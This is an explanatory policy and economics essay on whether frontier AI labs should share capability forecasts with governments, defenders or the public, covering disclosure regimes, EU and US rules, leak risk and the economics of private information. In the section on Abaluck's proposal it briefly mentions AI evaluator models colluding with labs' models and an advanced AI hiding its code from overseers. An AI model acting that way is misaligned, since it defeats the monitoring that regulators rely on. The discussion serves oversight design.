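Belfield lists eight things a company could share before a training run. Only one, the model's expected capability level, is a capability forecast. The other seven are the run's start and end dates, its compute, its training data, the location and ownership of the data centre, the security around it, how the company will watch for surprises during training, and who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

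To decide which items a company should publish, Belfield applies the test in the Seoul commitments, which weighs commercial harm against the benefit to society. Commercial sensitivity alone is therefore not enough reason to withhold an item. Belfield says publishing the expected capability level could reveal information about performance and costs to competitors, but could also improve risk assessment and make companies more accountable. These are the right things to compare, but he says only that someone must weigh them, not which matters more. The same is true of his discussion of dates, compute, data and location. He would ask companies, researchers and civil society what is too sensitive to publish.

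Belfield is more definite about information that could help an attacker. A company could say publicly whether it thinks its security is good enough, and tell only its home government which of the think tank RAND's five security levels it has reached. A lab could similarly announce that its next model will probably approach its hacking threshold, and give only the government the probability, the small-run results and the planned dates. After training, officials could compare the prediction with the model's test scores. He also expects that, unlike trading such information privately with competitors, giving it to a government should not raise competition-law concerns.

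The government then has to decide whether to tell its allies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers this choice for the British and American AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and their partner institutes abroad. She argues that the institutes should by default share information, such as standards for testing models, that is not a company's property and could not help others build more capable models or harm national security if it leaked. They should normally withhold the most sensitive information, such as model weights, or share it only with particular trusted allies.

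Thurnherr puts capability forecasts in a "gray area" between these, where the institutes would decide case by case. Sharing forecasts could help countries anticipate risks and agree on them, but a leaked forecast could tempt criminals to target the model.

Thurnherr's scheme treats test results from an unreleased model as more sensitive than forecasts. That makes sense for a forecast that an institute makes from public data, but a lab's own forecast, based on its small training runs, may reveal almost as much as the test results that follow a few months later. An institute that receives such a forecast in confidence should probably protect it as carefully as the test results. She warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that spreads it too widely, unless the law requires them to provide it.

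### Getting a warning to people who can act

Governments cannot repair every hospital's computers themselves, so warnings also have to reach people outside government. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a system for sharing these warnings. It covers capabilities that could threaten public safety or security, many of which also have defensive uses. The system is modeled on how security researchers report software flaws privately so that someone can fix them before criminals find out.

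A "finder", such as a lab or an outside evaluator, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders" who can act on it. In the paper's cyber example, a lab discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the government and AI developers find and fix weaknesses using the model's new ability. In a biological case, the defenders might include companies that make DNA to order, which could improve how they screen orders.

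The system handles capabilities that someone has already found. A forecast would start the same process earlier, but defenders couldn't use the model to search for flaws because it wouldn't exist yet. In the hacking case, they could spend the extra months fixing known weaknesses, hiring staff and agreeing who would get early access to the model. The coordinator would have to judge a probability instead of a test result, and might receive several forecasts that never came true.

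According to the paper, defenders have time to respond only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. This is a stronger reason for confidentiality once a model exists than at the forecasting stage, when nobody can get the model even if everyone knows it is coming. Keeping an early forecast secret therefore mainly protects the lab from its rivals, and perhaps from thieves who would use the time to plan.

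Labs may want something in return for sharing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that labs tell selected government agencies about a model's capabilities and safety measures before using it internally, and that labs and agencies draw up emergency plans together. It suggests that governments could offer access to energy and better security in exchange. A lab might accept such a deal even if it expected to lose a little of its lead.

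### Letting the regulator make the forecast

A government that relies on a lab's own forecast has to trust the lab to make it honestly. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes that labs open their records to outside forecasters instead. These "evaluators" would be AI models, run by a government agency or its contractor, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab. Each would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead if the lab carried on with its current plans.

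If the estimated probability of a disaster rose above a set level, regulation would require the lab to pause development of its most advanced models while human auditors investigated. The lab could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Under many existing proposals, regulation would begin only after a model had demonstrated a dangerous ability, which Abaluck thinks may be too late.

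A rule like this needs forecasts as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, a lab releases a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards. The question is whether, by June 1, 2029, at least a million people worldwide will die in an AI-assisted biological incident to which access to the model contributed substantially. The forecast covers only a release without those safeguards, so it can show that some action is needed but not which would work best.

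Abaluck wants evidence that the evaluators are accurate before anyone relies on them. They would first have to use their inside information to beat public forecasts of fairly ordinary events, such as the release dates of new models or the scores of unreleased ones. Then they would predict warning signs of catastrophe, including how much AI can speed up the training of other models, how well it solves laboratory problems in biology and how easily it persuades people to do things. They would also have to outperform prediction markets and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. On the public questions Abaluck examined, the best models did about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. Models have improved since, but those questions did not test how well they could forecast with a lab's private records.

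Success at forecasting common events would still be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. Suppose the evaluators put the risk of disaster at 1 percent on 20 separate occasions. If they were right, the chance of no disaster across all 20 would be 82 percent. If the true risk were 3 percent each time, the chance would still be 54 percent. Twenty occasions without a disaster would hardly show which figure was correct, yet a regulator might allow one level of risk and forbid the other. Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work, though he says a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would call for immediate action.

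To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on secure computers with no outgoing network connection and output only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. To make it harder for evaluators to collude with the labs' models, Abaluck would use several models from different sources and not tell labs which ones. Labs that deliberately hid information could face heavy fines, lose permission to train models or face criminal charges. He concedes that nobody can entirely prevent an advanced AI from hiding its code from the evaluators.

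Rivals might learn about a lab's progress even if its probabilities stay secret. If a regulator ordered one lab to pause, its rivals would soon notice and would learn that the lab had been close to something dangerous. They might then speed up, unless the regulator was ready to stop them at the same point. The regulator could at least check how close they were, since the evaluators would work inside every leading lab.

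### What labs must already report

Four sets of rules come closest to a duty to share forecasts. Only the EU code clearly requires one.

| Rules | What they require | Who receives it | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment, where appropriate before training, which implies a forecast | Home government or a body it appoints | How the company carries out its commitments, with exceptions | Voluntary |
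| EU code of practice | Forecast of when the lab will exceed its highest risk tier so far | EU AI Office | Summaries where needed, without sensitive details | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework and release reports, but not the internal-use summaries | In force since January 1, 2026 |
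| New York's RAISE Act | Assessment of risk from internal use of models | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Release reports, but not the internal-use summaries | Adopted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |

#### The Seoul commitments

In Commitment I of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training." The text does not mention forecasts, but an assessment before training has to be a prediction because the model does not exist yet. In Commitment II, companies also promise to monitor how close a model is to a threshold of intolerable risk.

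Under Commitment VII, companies should still share details that are unsuitable for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters, again "as appropriate." OpenAI and Anthropic would report to the US government, Mistral to the French government and Zhipu to the Chinese government, and none of these governments would have to pass the information to the others. The UK government (2024) had added more companies to the original sixteen by February 2025, but the promises remain voluntary, and each company decides what is appropriate.

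#### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each company that signs it to write a safety framework that divides serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

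The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For hacking, a lab could meet this requirement by reporting a 70 percent chance within 12 months and 90 percent within 24, and giving its reasons. It would then be sharing the conclusion, the number and at least some of the evidence. The code also lets companies use estimates they produce with other developers, and requires them to make their best efforts to gather relevant data after releasing a model.

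A company must let the EU's AI Office see the unredacted framework within five business days of giving it final approval. It must also send the office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. The report must describe in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in their capabilities. The company must usually update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If it discovers scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities, it may have to describe those too, which comes close to sharing a method.

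The public receives much less, because a company has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. It could therefore give the AI Office a date and a probability without publishing either. The code says that information about future developments may change, which should make labs less afraid to give an honest estimate.

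But a lab can choose its own tiers, so two labs' forecasts may refer to different abilities. A lab could also give a range too wide to be useful, and Measure 1.1 does not require it to score its old estimates against what happened. METR's (2025) template safety framework, based mainly on the code, has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. If labs adopted the template, their forecasts could be easier to compare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends that companies assign models to risk tiers repeatedly, starting before pretraining and using capability estimates. That would produce a separate forecast for each training run.

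The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. For companies that sign the code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to the code and Meta had refused. Developers that haven't signed must still notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they don't have to predict in that notice what the model will be able to do.

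#### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

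These summaries cover models the company is using, so they don't have to include forecasts about its next model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and a company might foresee that a model it already uses will become more dangerous with better tools. But in the hacking case, the lab could file every summary on time without mentioning its 70 percent estimate.

The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. Developers publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, but they can redact trade secrets if they explain what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab that volunteered an honest forecast would probably face little risk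 under this rule if the forecast turned out wrong.

New York's law will similarly require large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Charnock and colleagues note that these summaries will be confidential. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the office can make further rules to implement the law. However, the reporting duty covers present risks, not forecasts.

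An American lab that follows all these rules may therefore have to give a dated forecast to EU regulators but not to regulators in California or New York. The US federal government would receive the forecast only if the lab chose to share it under the Seoul commitments or some other arrangement.

### Leaks, and warnings that reveal their source

Confidential sharing works only if nobody leaks the forecast, and a leak becomes more likely as more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a forecast has a 1 percent chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with 10 people and about 87 percent with 200. Evaluators and a small team of officials might keep the forecast secret, but thousands of hospitals could not.

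The agency can reduce this risk by passing on instructions instead of the forecast. It might tell hospitals to install certain updates by June. But a hospital manager with a tight budget may ignore an order that comes without a reason, so persuading more people to prepare may require revealing more of the forecast. An unusually urgent campaign could also suggest to rivals that some lab expects a breakthrough.

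A leak could also leave the public worse off than an announcement would, because rivals might learn the forecast from a well-placed source while hospitals hear only rumours. An agency should therefore have a public version ready to release quickly if the forecast leaks.

### Officials who need the lab's goodwill

An institute that depends on labs' voluntary cooperation has a reason to avoid upsetting them, so it may accept a vague forecast or hesitate to pass on an alarming one. The government could offer a lab energy or security in exchange for information, but such a deal might also make officials more reluctant to slow the lab down. A legal duty to report reduces the need for voluntary cooperation, although officials may still need the lab's experts to explain the forecast.

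A security agency that learns of a powerful new hacking capability may want to use it against other countries, and could then prefer to leave some weaknesses unfixed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that the US government credibly signal to other countries that it does not intend to turn such a capability into a weapon, but this would be hard to do while keeping the capability secret. Confidential sharing also means that only a few executives and officials know about the most advanced AI, which Kokotajlo fears could let them seize power.

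### Reports that nobody has time to use

Receiving a forecast is much easier than acting on it. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office's work. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, praised the staff but said that urgent deadlines took up the staff's time. They called for a special foresight unit and for the AI safety team to grow to 100 people. The Office has since prepared for its enforcement powers, but those are for making companies comply, not for preparing society for what the companies' forecasts predict.

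The American proposals face a similar problem. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that no US agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as AI that deceives people or acts on its own. It also warned that unclear definitions could lead companies to report too much for fear of liability, overwhelming the people who read the reports. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review safety incident reports, but does not require it to review the quarterly summaries. The law also expressly lets the Office pass incident reports to the federal government, but gives no such permission for the summaries.

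Forecasts about hacking are relatively well suited to sharing with a limited audience, because cybersecurity agencies already exist and know whom to call. But an official who receives a forecast that AI will soon do most of a lab's research might have no plan for it and nobody to send it to.

### A public that cannot check

People outside the channel have to trust both the lab and the government. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate the risks in its reports if no outsider can examine its models. They think the company has little incentive to do so, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use against it later. That argument is weaker for a forecast than for a report on an existing model, because a lab that gave too low a probability could call it an honest mistake, and one wrong forecast would not prove otherwise.

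Independent auditors could examine the evidence on the public's behalf. New York's bill originally required developers to hire them, and California's AI policy working group also recommended outside audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final laws in both states left this requirement out. A lab can still admit auditors voluntarily, as Anthropic did for METR's assessment, but it can also decide how much of their evidence the auditors may publish.

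The forecast could also be published later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs could first tell regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, then publish this after a short delay. A regulator could do the same with forecasts by keeping the original sealed and releasing it once the predicted date had passed. Rivals would gain little from a year-old estimate, while everyone could see how accurate the lab had been and whether officials had acted on the warning. But anyone the agency had not warned would get the information too late to prepare.

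## When a forecast loses its value once others know it

A lab's forecast goes out of date once everyone can see whether the capability arrived. Until then, the lab can trade on it, for example by buying chips from a supplier who doesn't know that demand is about to rise. It can also use it to plan, such as by improving its security before the capability arrives. Publishing the forecast removes most of the gains from trading but few of the gains from planning. How much a lab loses by sharing therefore depends on how it intended to use the forecast and how long it would otherwise have been the only one to know it.

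### Early knowledge that makes nobody richer overall

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will find out anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery is knowledge of something that stays hidden until somebody looks for it, such as a physical law.

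A capability forecast is a mixed case because its outcome becomes public in time, as the weather does, but only if somebody builds the model. Hirshleifer discusses a similar case, an alloy that would make nuclear fusion power cheap. An investor cares about the chance that somebody makes the alloy in time, which is lower than the chance that it is possible. The 70 percent in the hacking case could likewise combine a 90 percent chance that the lab's approach works with a 78 percent chance that the lab finishes within the year. Suppliers and investors can use the combined figure much as they would use a weather forecast.

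In Hirshleifer's simplest model, people can trade corn, but nobody can grow more. Each person has 100 units now and next year will have 200 if the weather is good, which has a 60 percent chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can also trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in good weather or only in bad. A claim to one unit trades for 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out in good weather and 0.5 if it pays out in bad.

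Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. That person's 80 bad-weather claims will be worthless, but the person can still sell them for 40 units of today's corn and use that corn to buy 133 more good-weather claims. The person ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. The harvest is no larger, so all the extra corn comes from other people.

If everyone learns at once that the weather will be good, the price of good-weather claims rises to 0.5, the price of bad-weather claims falls to zero, and everyone ends up with the same 200 units as before. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for this knowledge because it has no social value, even though its private value is large.

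Early public news can do harm even when no rival hears it, because it removes the chance to insure. A farmer who does well in wet years and one who does well in dry years may want to agree in advance to share their harvests. Once both have heard the weather forecast, the one it favors will refuse. Hirshleifer shows that cautious people in this position would pay to delay the news until they have traded. Similarly, a translation agency that a new model could ruin might want to insure itself before a lab publishes its forecast.

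### When the knowledge changes what people do

The result no longer holds when people can use the knowledge to produce something. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can invest one unit of today's corn to get 2.5 units next year, but must choose whether the return comes in good weather or in bad. At the old prices, 2.5 units of good-weather corn sell for 0.75 and 2.5 units of bad-weather corn sell for 1.25, so everyone invests for bad weather.

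Someone who secretly knows that the weather will be good still invests for bad weather, like everyone else, because bad-weather claims sell for more. That person therefore misallocates real resources despite knowing better. If the news is public, prices change, everyone invests for good weather, and the community has 2.5 more units per person.

The person with the secret would still rather keep it. In good weather, that person ends up with 337.5 units if nobody else knows, compared with 202.5 if everybody does. Publishing the secret creates wealth, but the person who publishes it gets only a small share.

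A hospital that repairs its computers because of a forecast also puts resources to better use. Selling a chip contract to a different buyer may bring no such improvement if the chips would do the same work either way.

### An example with chips and a defender

Suppose a unit of computing capacity will be worth 100 if a certain capability arrives and 20 if it doesn't. Traders put the chance of the capability arriving at 30 percent, so a unit costs 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. The lab puts the chance at 80 percent, which makes a unit worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. If the lab is right, it gains an average of 40 per unit by buying before anyone else knows. If it publishes its forecast first and traders believe it, the price rises to 84 and the seller gets the 40 instead.

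Now add a defender, such as a hospital, that will lose 30 if the capability arrives but can prevent the loss by spending 10 in advance. At 30 percent the expected loss is 9, so preparing isn't worth the cost. At 80 percent the expected loss is 24, so the hospital prepares and is better off by 14 in expectation.

The table shows the average gains and losses if 80 percent is correct. It counts a sale at 84 as a fair trade and leaves out any response by rival labs.

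| | Lab stays silent | Lab publishes, then buys | Lab buys, then publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| Seller | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Defender | −24 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | −24 | −10 | −10 |

Publishing makes everyone better off by a total of 14, but a lab that publishes before it buys gives up 40. The warning is worth only 14 to the hospital, so the hospital can't pay the lab enough to cover that loss. Three such hospitals could, because together they would gain 42. Hirshleifer notes that selling information might be even more profitable than trading on it, but that buyers may find it hard to tell who has any.

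The last column is based on another of Hirshleifer's observations. Someone who has already traded on a secret has an incentive to publicise it, because the news raises the value of what they bought. Once a lab has signed its chip contracts, it no longer loses anything in this market by sharing its forecast. The figures would be the same, without the lab having to buy first, if it told only the hospital in confidence and the hospital kept quiet.

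The lab's delay can hurt the hospital, though. If the lab takes so long to buy that the hospital can prevent only half the damage, preparing saves 12 on average and costs 10, so the gain shrinks from 14 to 2. If the hospital can prevent only a third, preparing saves 8, which is less than it costs, so the hospital won't prepare.

The social gain also depends on what people believed beforehand. The hospital prepares once the chance is above one in three. If the market's estimate was already 40 percent, the hospital would have been preparing anyway, and publishing the 80 percent figure would have moved 32 from the lab to the seller without preventing any harm.

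In this example, a forecast doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth acting on. If the market's 30 percent is right, the hospital spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 9, a net loss of 1. If the lab's figure is right, preparing gains it 14. The hospital should therefore prepare as long as it thinks there is more than about a 7 percent chance that the lab's figure is correct. It would need much better evidence to justify a defence that cost nearly as much as the damage.

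Chip prices can also guide decisions about how many chips to make. If another chip costs 60 to make, no manufacturer will make it at a price of 44, but one will at 84, and the extra chip is then worth 24 more than it cost. People who think more chips would bring dangerous AI closer would count the extra chip as a harm.

In practice, the lab might gain less than 40. Hirshleifer gives the example of Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce his patent, largely without success. Whitney could instead have used his early knowledge to speculate on cotton, land for growing it, or sites along the routes it would travel. But he had limited money to invest, and cotton prices depended on much besides his machine. A lab that buys chips ahead of a breakthrough takes similar risks. It could be right about the capability and still lose money if a recession or a better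 chip pushed the price down.

### Which uses survive disclosure

Disclosure most clearly spoils a forecast when a lab is using it to buy chips and electricity, because sellers who know the forecast can charge more unless the lab has already fixed its prices by contract. Hiring is similar, because a researcher who learns that a lab expects a breakthrough and needs people for it can ask for more money.

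A lab raising money is selling shares, so it profits when investors are too optimistic. Suppose investors think a lab is worth $100 billion, but the lab privately forecasts that its next model will be late, which would make it worth $80 billion. If it sells a tenth of its shares before anyone finds out, it raises $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion. It would lose that $2 billion gain if it disclosed the forecast before the sale. If the private forecast is better than investors expect, the lab will want them to know, but investors then have to decide whether to believe it.

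A lab can also use a forecast to time a product launch for when competitors have nothing similar to offer. A competitor that knows the date can prepare an announcement or a price cut for the same week.

A forecast used to plan safeguards keeps its value once others know it, because the lab needs better server security whether or not anyone else knows what the next model will do. It may need that security a little sooner if publication attracts thieves.

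A forecast can also help a lab choose its research. If the next model will probably fix a weakness by itself, the lab's engineers can stop building a workaround, and they save the same amount of time whether or not others know. If the lab shares the forecast, though, it loses its advantage over rivals who would otherwise have kept wasting their time. Buck Shlegeris gives an example in *How useful is the information you get* (2026), an essay published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that simply doing more reinforcement learning on AI agents would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Publishing that would have saved other people, including OpenAI's competitors, a good deal of misdirected effort.

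Some uses of a forecast become more valuable when others know it. A lab earns more from a powerful model if customers have software, data and trained staff ready for it, and they will invest in these only if they expect the model. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that labs have "incredibly less domain expertise" in every field other than AI, which gives them a strong reason to trade with the rest of the world.

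This could change the lab's decision. Suppose a software company can spend 6 on a medical tool that will bring in 15 if the capability arrives. If the company puts the chance of that at 30 percent, it expects to bring in 4.5 and doesn't build the tool, while at 80 percent it expects 12 and does. If the lab earns an extra 20 from each such tool when the capability arrives, it can expect to gain 16 from each company that publication persuades to build one. Three companies would bring the lab 48, more than the 40 it gives up on chips. A lab with many customers and most of its chips already under contract could therefore gain by publishing, even if it cared only about money.

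### How a lab's purchases reveal its forecast

A lab that keeps its forecast private may still reveal it, because the lab has to buy things to profit from the forecast. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models how much prices reveal of what informed buyers know. Some traders pay to learn part of what will determine an asset's return, and the others see only its price. When the informed traders expect a high return, they buy and push the price up, so the others can infer that somebody probably has good news. But the price also rises when the asset is scarce, and the uninformed traders can't tell the two causes apart.

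Grossman and Stiglitz show that watching the price is equivalent to seeing this signal:

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄)

Here θ is what the informed traders know, x is the supply of the asset and x̄ is the average supply. An unusual supply distorts the signal more if traders dislike risk more (a) or if a lot remains uncertain even to the informed traders (σ²), because they then trade cautiously. It distorts the signal less if a larger fraction of traders is informed (λ).

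A chip supplier faces the same problem when a lab places an unusually large order. Suppose the supplier sees a 25 percent chance that the lab privately expects a breakthrough. A lab that expects one would place such an order 60 percent of the time, while a lab that doesn't would still do so 20 percent of the time, perhaps because it has more customers to serve. The supplier should raise its estimate to 50 percent after one large order and to 75 percent after a second, if the two orders are independent.

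So the gain from secrecy shrinks as the lab acts on its forecast. In the earlier example, suppose the price rises by 4 with every unit the lab buys. Ten units then cost 44, 48 and so on up to 80, and the lab gains 220 instead of the 400 it would have gained at a constant price. If it published the forecast before buying, it would lose only that 220.

Hiding the purchases better may help less than expected. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, greater random variation in supply makes it harder to infer from prices what informed traders know, but it also makes being informed more profitable, so more traders pay for information. The two effects cancel exactly, and prices reveal as much as before. If labs disguised their orders, analysts might similarly spend more on finding out the reasons for them.

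These results assume a market of many traders, each too small to affect the price. A leading lab may be one of a few very large customers, and it can split its orders, buy through cloud companies or negotiate contracts with unpublished prices. The theory explains why purchases reveal information, but it doesn't establish whether a supplier learns most of a lab's forecast from them or hardly any.

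Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can't reveal everything when information is costly. If they did, nobody would pay to be informed, prices would then reveal nothing, and it would become worth paying again. By the same reasoning, traders who forecast only to trade would stop if they had to publish their forecasts, but labs would still need forecasts to plan their training runs and safeguards. A duty to publish would mainly discourage forecasting that served only to outguess suppliers or investors, which on Hirshleifer's account adds little to total wealth anyway.

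Economists have not settled how much information gathering is too little or too much, even in ordinary financial markets. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they had not examined the social benefits of information. More than four decades later, Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) write that the welfare effects of proposals to subsidise information gathering, or to tax the trading that exploits the information, remain "largely unexplored."

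### How long insiders stay ahead

A lab can benefit from a private forecast only until others catch up. To estimate how far ahead insiders are, Shlegeris asked how many months into the future a crystal ball would have to show him to be as useful as a job at a leading lab, if he only wanted to learn things that help make AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months, and he reports that lab employees he asked gave a similar median.

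This estimate is for an unusually well-informed outsider, who talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours. A hospital manager would be much further behind. A lab's chief executive would be further ahead than an ordinary employee, because labs keep some secrets from their own staff. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's access probably closes more than half of the gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. If one can measure that gap in months, the chief executive would be between 2.5 and 5 months ahead of him.

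His best examples of valuable secrets are older and mostly lasted longer:

- OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. Shlegeris would have liked to know how much more intelligent it was than people might have expected.
- OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. An early version existed by November 2023, and the release came in September 2024.
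- People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training data, so they would have helped outsiders predict progress. Shlegeris doesn't say how long the others had known.

He thinks such secrets have become rarer, because competition pushes labs to release models sooner. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in 2026, it still published test results a month after it started using the model internally. Insiders can also be as surprised as anyone. The reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.

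Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, is narrower. It covers only capabilities and runs until the public announcement, whereas Shlegeris counts a rumour as knowledge. That may explain much of the difference between the two figures. One commenter doubted that secrecy of this length hides much. The commenter argued that everyone already knew what AI models still lacked, such as better memory and fewer hallucinations, so an outsider told that a lab was three to nine months ahead could guess what it was ahead on. On that view, keeping a forecast private mostly hides its date.

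A commenter on *How useful is the information you get* thought insiders could be much further ahead in their knowledge of unproven ideas, since people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows that it will work. Many of these ideas fail, but the commenter found them a far better guide than what people post online. Knowing about them could improve a long-range forecast even if the lab has no finished result to hide.

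The same commenter believed that labs learn each other's secrets more readily than the public does. If so, the lab's lead over its rivals is shorter than its lead over everyone else. That would strengthen the case for publishing, because a forecast would reveal less to rivals than to defenders who rely on public information. Three of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also doubted that labs could keep an advantage for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries. But labs can misjudge what their rivals know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the training method behind o1.

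Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. That lag is the time others take to match a model after its release, often with the help of its outputs, so it doesn't show how long they would have taken to learn of the model's abilities if the lab had said nothing.

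All of this is weak evidence about forecasts. The two main estimates are personal guesses, and Shlegeris says he is not very sure of his and would like somebody to do a proper survey. His examples come from a few companies and can include only secrets that eventually came out. Most importantly, they are about models and results that already existed. A forecast may come much earlier but is also much less certain. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected over three years, "plus or minus a year or two," but that he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would be. If a lab's long-range dates can be off by a year, an extra 2.5 months of information may not make them much better than a careful outsider's. The extra information would matter more for forecasts about the next model, whose small training runs the lab has already seen.

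A lead of a few months also helps some people more than others. A lab may be able to sign a contract for chips within weeks, while a hospital may need a year to replace its old systems. If the lab learns something 2.5 months before everyone else, it has time to trade on it, but telling the hospital immediately would give it only 2.5 extra months, less than a quarter of the time it needs.

### If AI speeds up research

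Shlegeris and Kokotajlo both expect insiders' lead to grow if AI takes over much of AI research. Shlegeris thinks it will shrink first, as competition forces quicker releases. But a lab whose AI had helped it pull well ahead would face less pressure to release anything, and could keep its best models for its own research. Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of such a project would keep it secret for longer than labs do now.

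Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives two reasons for the gap to widen. First, he expects each month of a lab's lead to contain more progress. If research went three times as fast, a lead of 2.5 months would equal 7.5 months at the old pace. Second, he expects the lead to grow longer, because a lab racing to improve its models would want to skip the release work that doesn't help its own research, such as building filters against misuse, designing an interface and dealing with lawyers. The lab might also fear that each release would put more people out of work and provoke a government reaction.

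Patel would limit the gap by barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then test it themselves, but they would still have to guess what the lab expected from the next one.

In late 2026, anonymous sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the two companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, though they gave no measurements. They also said that people were debating whether to keep future models internal for good. The public did see some of what the models could do when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a lab that wants credit for such a result has to reveal the ability behind it.

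Having a better model is worth more than knowing that one is coming. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that Astra was probably "our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. It had raised the team's productivity so much that some plans moved up by six months. Publishing a forecast of Astra's abilities a year earlier would not have let anyone else use the model. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A lab would keep that gain even if it published its forecast. So as AI does more of the research, labs may keep a growing share of their advantage after disclosing their forecasts, unless the news makes rivals try harder to catch up.

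For everyone else, a longer lead makes early warning more valuable. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes AI more likely to outpace society's ability to understand it and react. Shlegeris adds that the public might be able to comment only after a lab had made irreversible decisions. Hospitals would still take about a year to replace their systems however fast AI research went. A warning that now comes one model ahead might therefore have to come several models ahead, when the lab's own forecast would be much less certain.

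## Whether a shared forecast makes rivals speed up or hold back

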